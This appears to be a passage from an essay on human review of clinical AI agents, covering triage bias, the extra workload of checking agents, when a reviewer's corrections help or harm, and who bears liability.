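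Suppose a triage agent underestimates the urgency of 3% of all cases, but 12% of cases involving older women who speak little of the local language. A nurse who sees one of these women a week would encounter about six of these errors in a year. Even if she caught all six, each could look like an isolated mistake. To see the pattern, the hospital would have to combine many nurses' cases and break them down by age, sex and language together.

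Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three remedies. Clinicians would treat AI output as one input among several in a clinical discussion, communities would have the power to suspend harmful systems, and institutions would take on liability that now falls on clinicians. The first seems hard to reconcile with their own premise that clinicians lack time, because discussion takes time. A community board could act on the pattern in the triage example, but it would meet too late to help the patient being triaged. Institutional liability looks the most practical, since it would give hospitals a financial reason to pay for slower review.

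According to the same viewpoint, oversight that depends on constant human availability is unrealistic in many poorer countries and may add risk. If a clinic has one clinician and 100 patients, an agent that waits for approval can delay care for sick people. Penda Health's tool in Nairobi avoids this problem because it checks the clinician's decisions, so care never has to wait for someone to approve the tool's decisions.

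### The extra work that staff expect

For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The interviewees expected agents to take over much of the documentation, scheduling and coordination, but many thought that checking the agents would use up some of the time saved.

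Mache and colleagues call this "second-order workload", meaning the work of monitoring an agent, correcting its mistakes and handling cases it can't. Some staff worried that watching several automated processes at once would fragment their attention. They also expected to remain responsible for the results. One physician said he couldn't tell a patient that the AI had done it.

Whether an agent saves its reviewer time depends on how reliable it is. In an invented example, a nurse spends five minutes on each of 40 referrals a day, or 200 minutes in total. After an agent takes over the referrals, she spends two minutes checking each one and 15 minutes repairing each faulty one.

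| Share of referrals that need repair | Checking | Repairs | Total | Change from 200 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 minutes | 60 minutes | 140 minutes | 60 fewer |
| 25% | 80 minutes | 150 minutes | 230 minutes | 30 more |

If the hospital has already cut staff because it expected to save an hour, the easiest way for the nurse to recover that time is to check less. She would then find and repair fewer faulty referrals, and the agent would appear to have improved.

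The staff were describing what they expected, mostly from systems they had not used. They had also volunteered, and each heard a standard description of agentic AI first, so the interviews can't show how much work oversight will add or how common these worries are. The interviews do suggest that hospitals should budget for checking an agent's work when they calculate what it will save. Staff were more comfortable delegating administrative tasks than clinical ones, which fits the AI Act's principle of matching oversight to risk.

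### The clinician as accountable guardrail

Defenders of clinician review usually begin with responsibility. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a framework for hospital doctors, argues that keeping a human in the loop is the best way to protect patients, limit liability and preserve clinical reasoning. Language models can invent plausible facts and miss details that a doctor considers automatically. The doctor also has to gather the information the model uses, so her skill still affects the result.

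*Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* takes a stricter position. It says a qualified clinician should review, edit and validate all clinically relevant output and take full responsibility for it. It also says hospitals should train staff for their particular roles and give autonomous diagnosis as an example of a high-risk or prohibited use. *Human-in-the-Loop as a Safety Guardrail* (2026), a letter in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, is about computing speed and hardware, although its title suggests a similar defence of human review.

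This defence is strongest on accountability. A harmed patient can question a named doctor, report the doctor to a regulator, or sue, and none of that works with a language model. A doctor can also examine the patient.

It is weaker on safety, because making someone responsible for an error doesn't make them able to find it. A patient can learn from a signature whom to blame, even if the signer read nothing. Review may "limit liability" for the hospital or the developer precisely because it exposes the doctor, which the BMJ article objects to.

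The defence would be more convincing with training and limits on use, which affect what the reviewer can catch, and with evidence that clinicians catch most of the dangerous errors under a normal workload. The research described earlier mostly suggests that they don't, although none of it measured what share of a live clinical agent's errors reviewers catch.

### When the reviewer makes a good decision worse

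The opposite criticism is that review can do harm even when the reviewer has time and takes it seriously. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, cites studies in which AI alone did better on complex medical reasoning than people using the same AI. These results contradict a long-standing assumption in medical informatics that a person and a computer together outperform either alone. The article notes, however, that such tasks don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice, and that many participants had never used advanced generative AI.

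A reviewer who can change decisions will correct some wrong ones and spoil some right ones. If both kinds of change matter equally, review helps only when:

**share wrong × share of wrong decisions corrected > share right × share of right decisions spoiled**

The table gives the highest share of right decisions that a reviewer can spoil before review does more harm than good.

| Share of AI decisions that are wrong | Reviewer corrects 30% of them | Reviewer corrects 80% of them |
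|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

A reviewer who corrects 30% of an agent's wrong decisions and wrongly overturns 1% of its right ones reduces total errors if the agent is wrong 5% of the time, but increases them if it is wrong 1% of the time. The same reviewer can therefore become harmful as the agent improves.

This result can reverse when errors differ in severity. If each error she corrects would have done ten times as much harm as each error she introduces, the limits in the table rise tenfold, and her review of the better agent is worthwhile again. That ratio is plausible when she stops a fatal dose and her own errors lead only to needless phone calls, but less plausible when she replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. Anyone arguing for removing the reviewer therefore needs evidence, for each task, about which errors she catches and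 which she introduces.

Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* gives examples of products that need less review. Oxipit's software reports normal chest X-rays on its own and removes them from radiologists' lists, while people regularly audit a sample. According to Hardian, Skin Analytics has shown that a developer can claim clinicians may "rely" on its product's output, whereas most developers tell them to "review" it. Hardian advises device makers, including Oxipit. Neither product is a language-model agent, and sorting X-rays is a much narrower task than interviewing a patient.

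Hardian accepts that such claims need stronger evidence. The claims would also partly address the BMJ's complaint, because a developer that tells clinicians to rely on its product has a harder time blaming them when the product fails. A developer that keeps a clinician in the loop can avoid producing that evidence and bearing much of the risk.

*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), based on interviews with 20 developers, implementers and users, reports that healthcare agents sold as autonomous still work under near-total human oversight because of safety, regulation and liability. Hippocratic AI's phone calls are a partial exception, although its agent does not diagnose. For other agents, a more accurate model would address only the safety concern. Regulation would still be an obstacle, and someone would still have to agree to pay when the agent is wrong.
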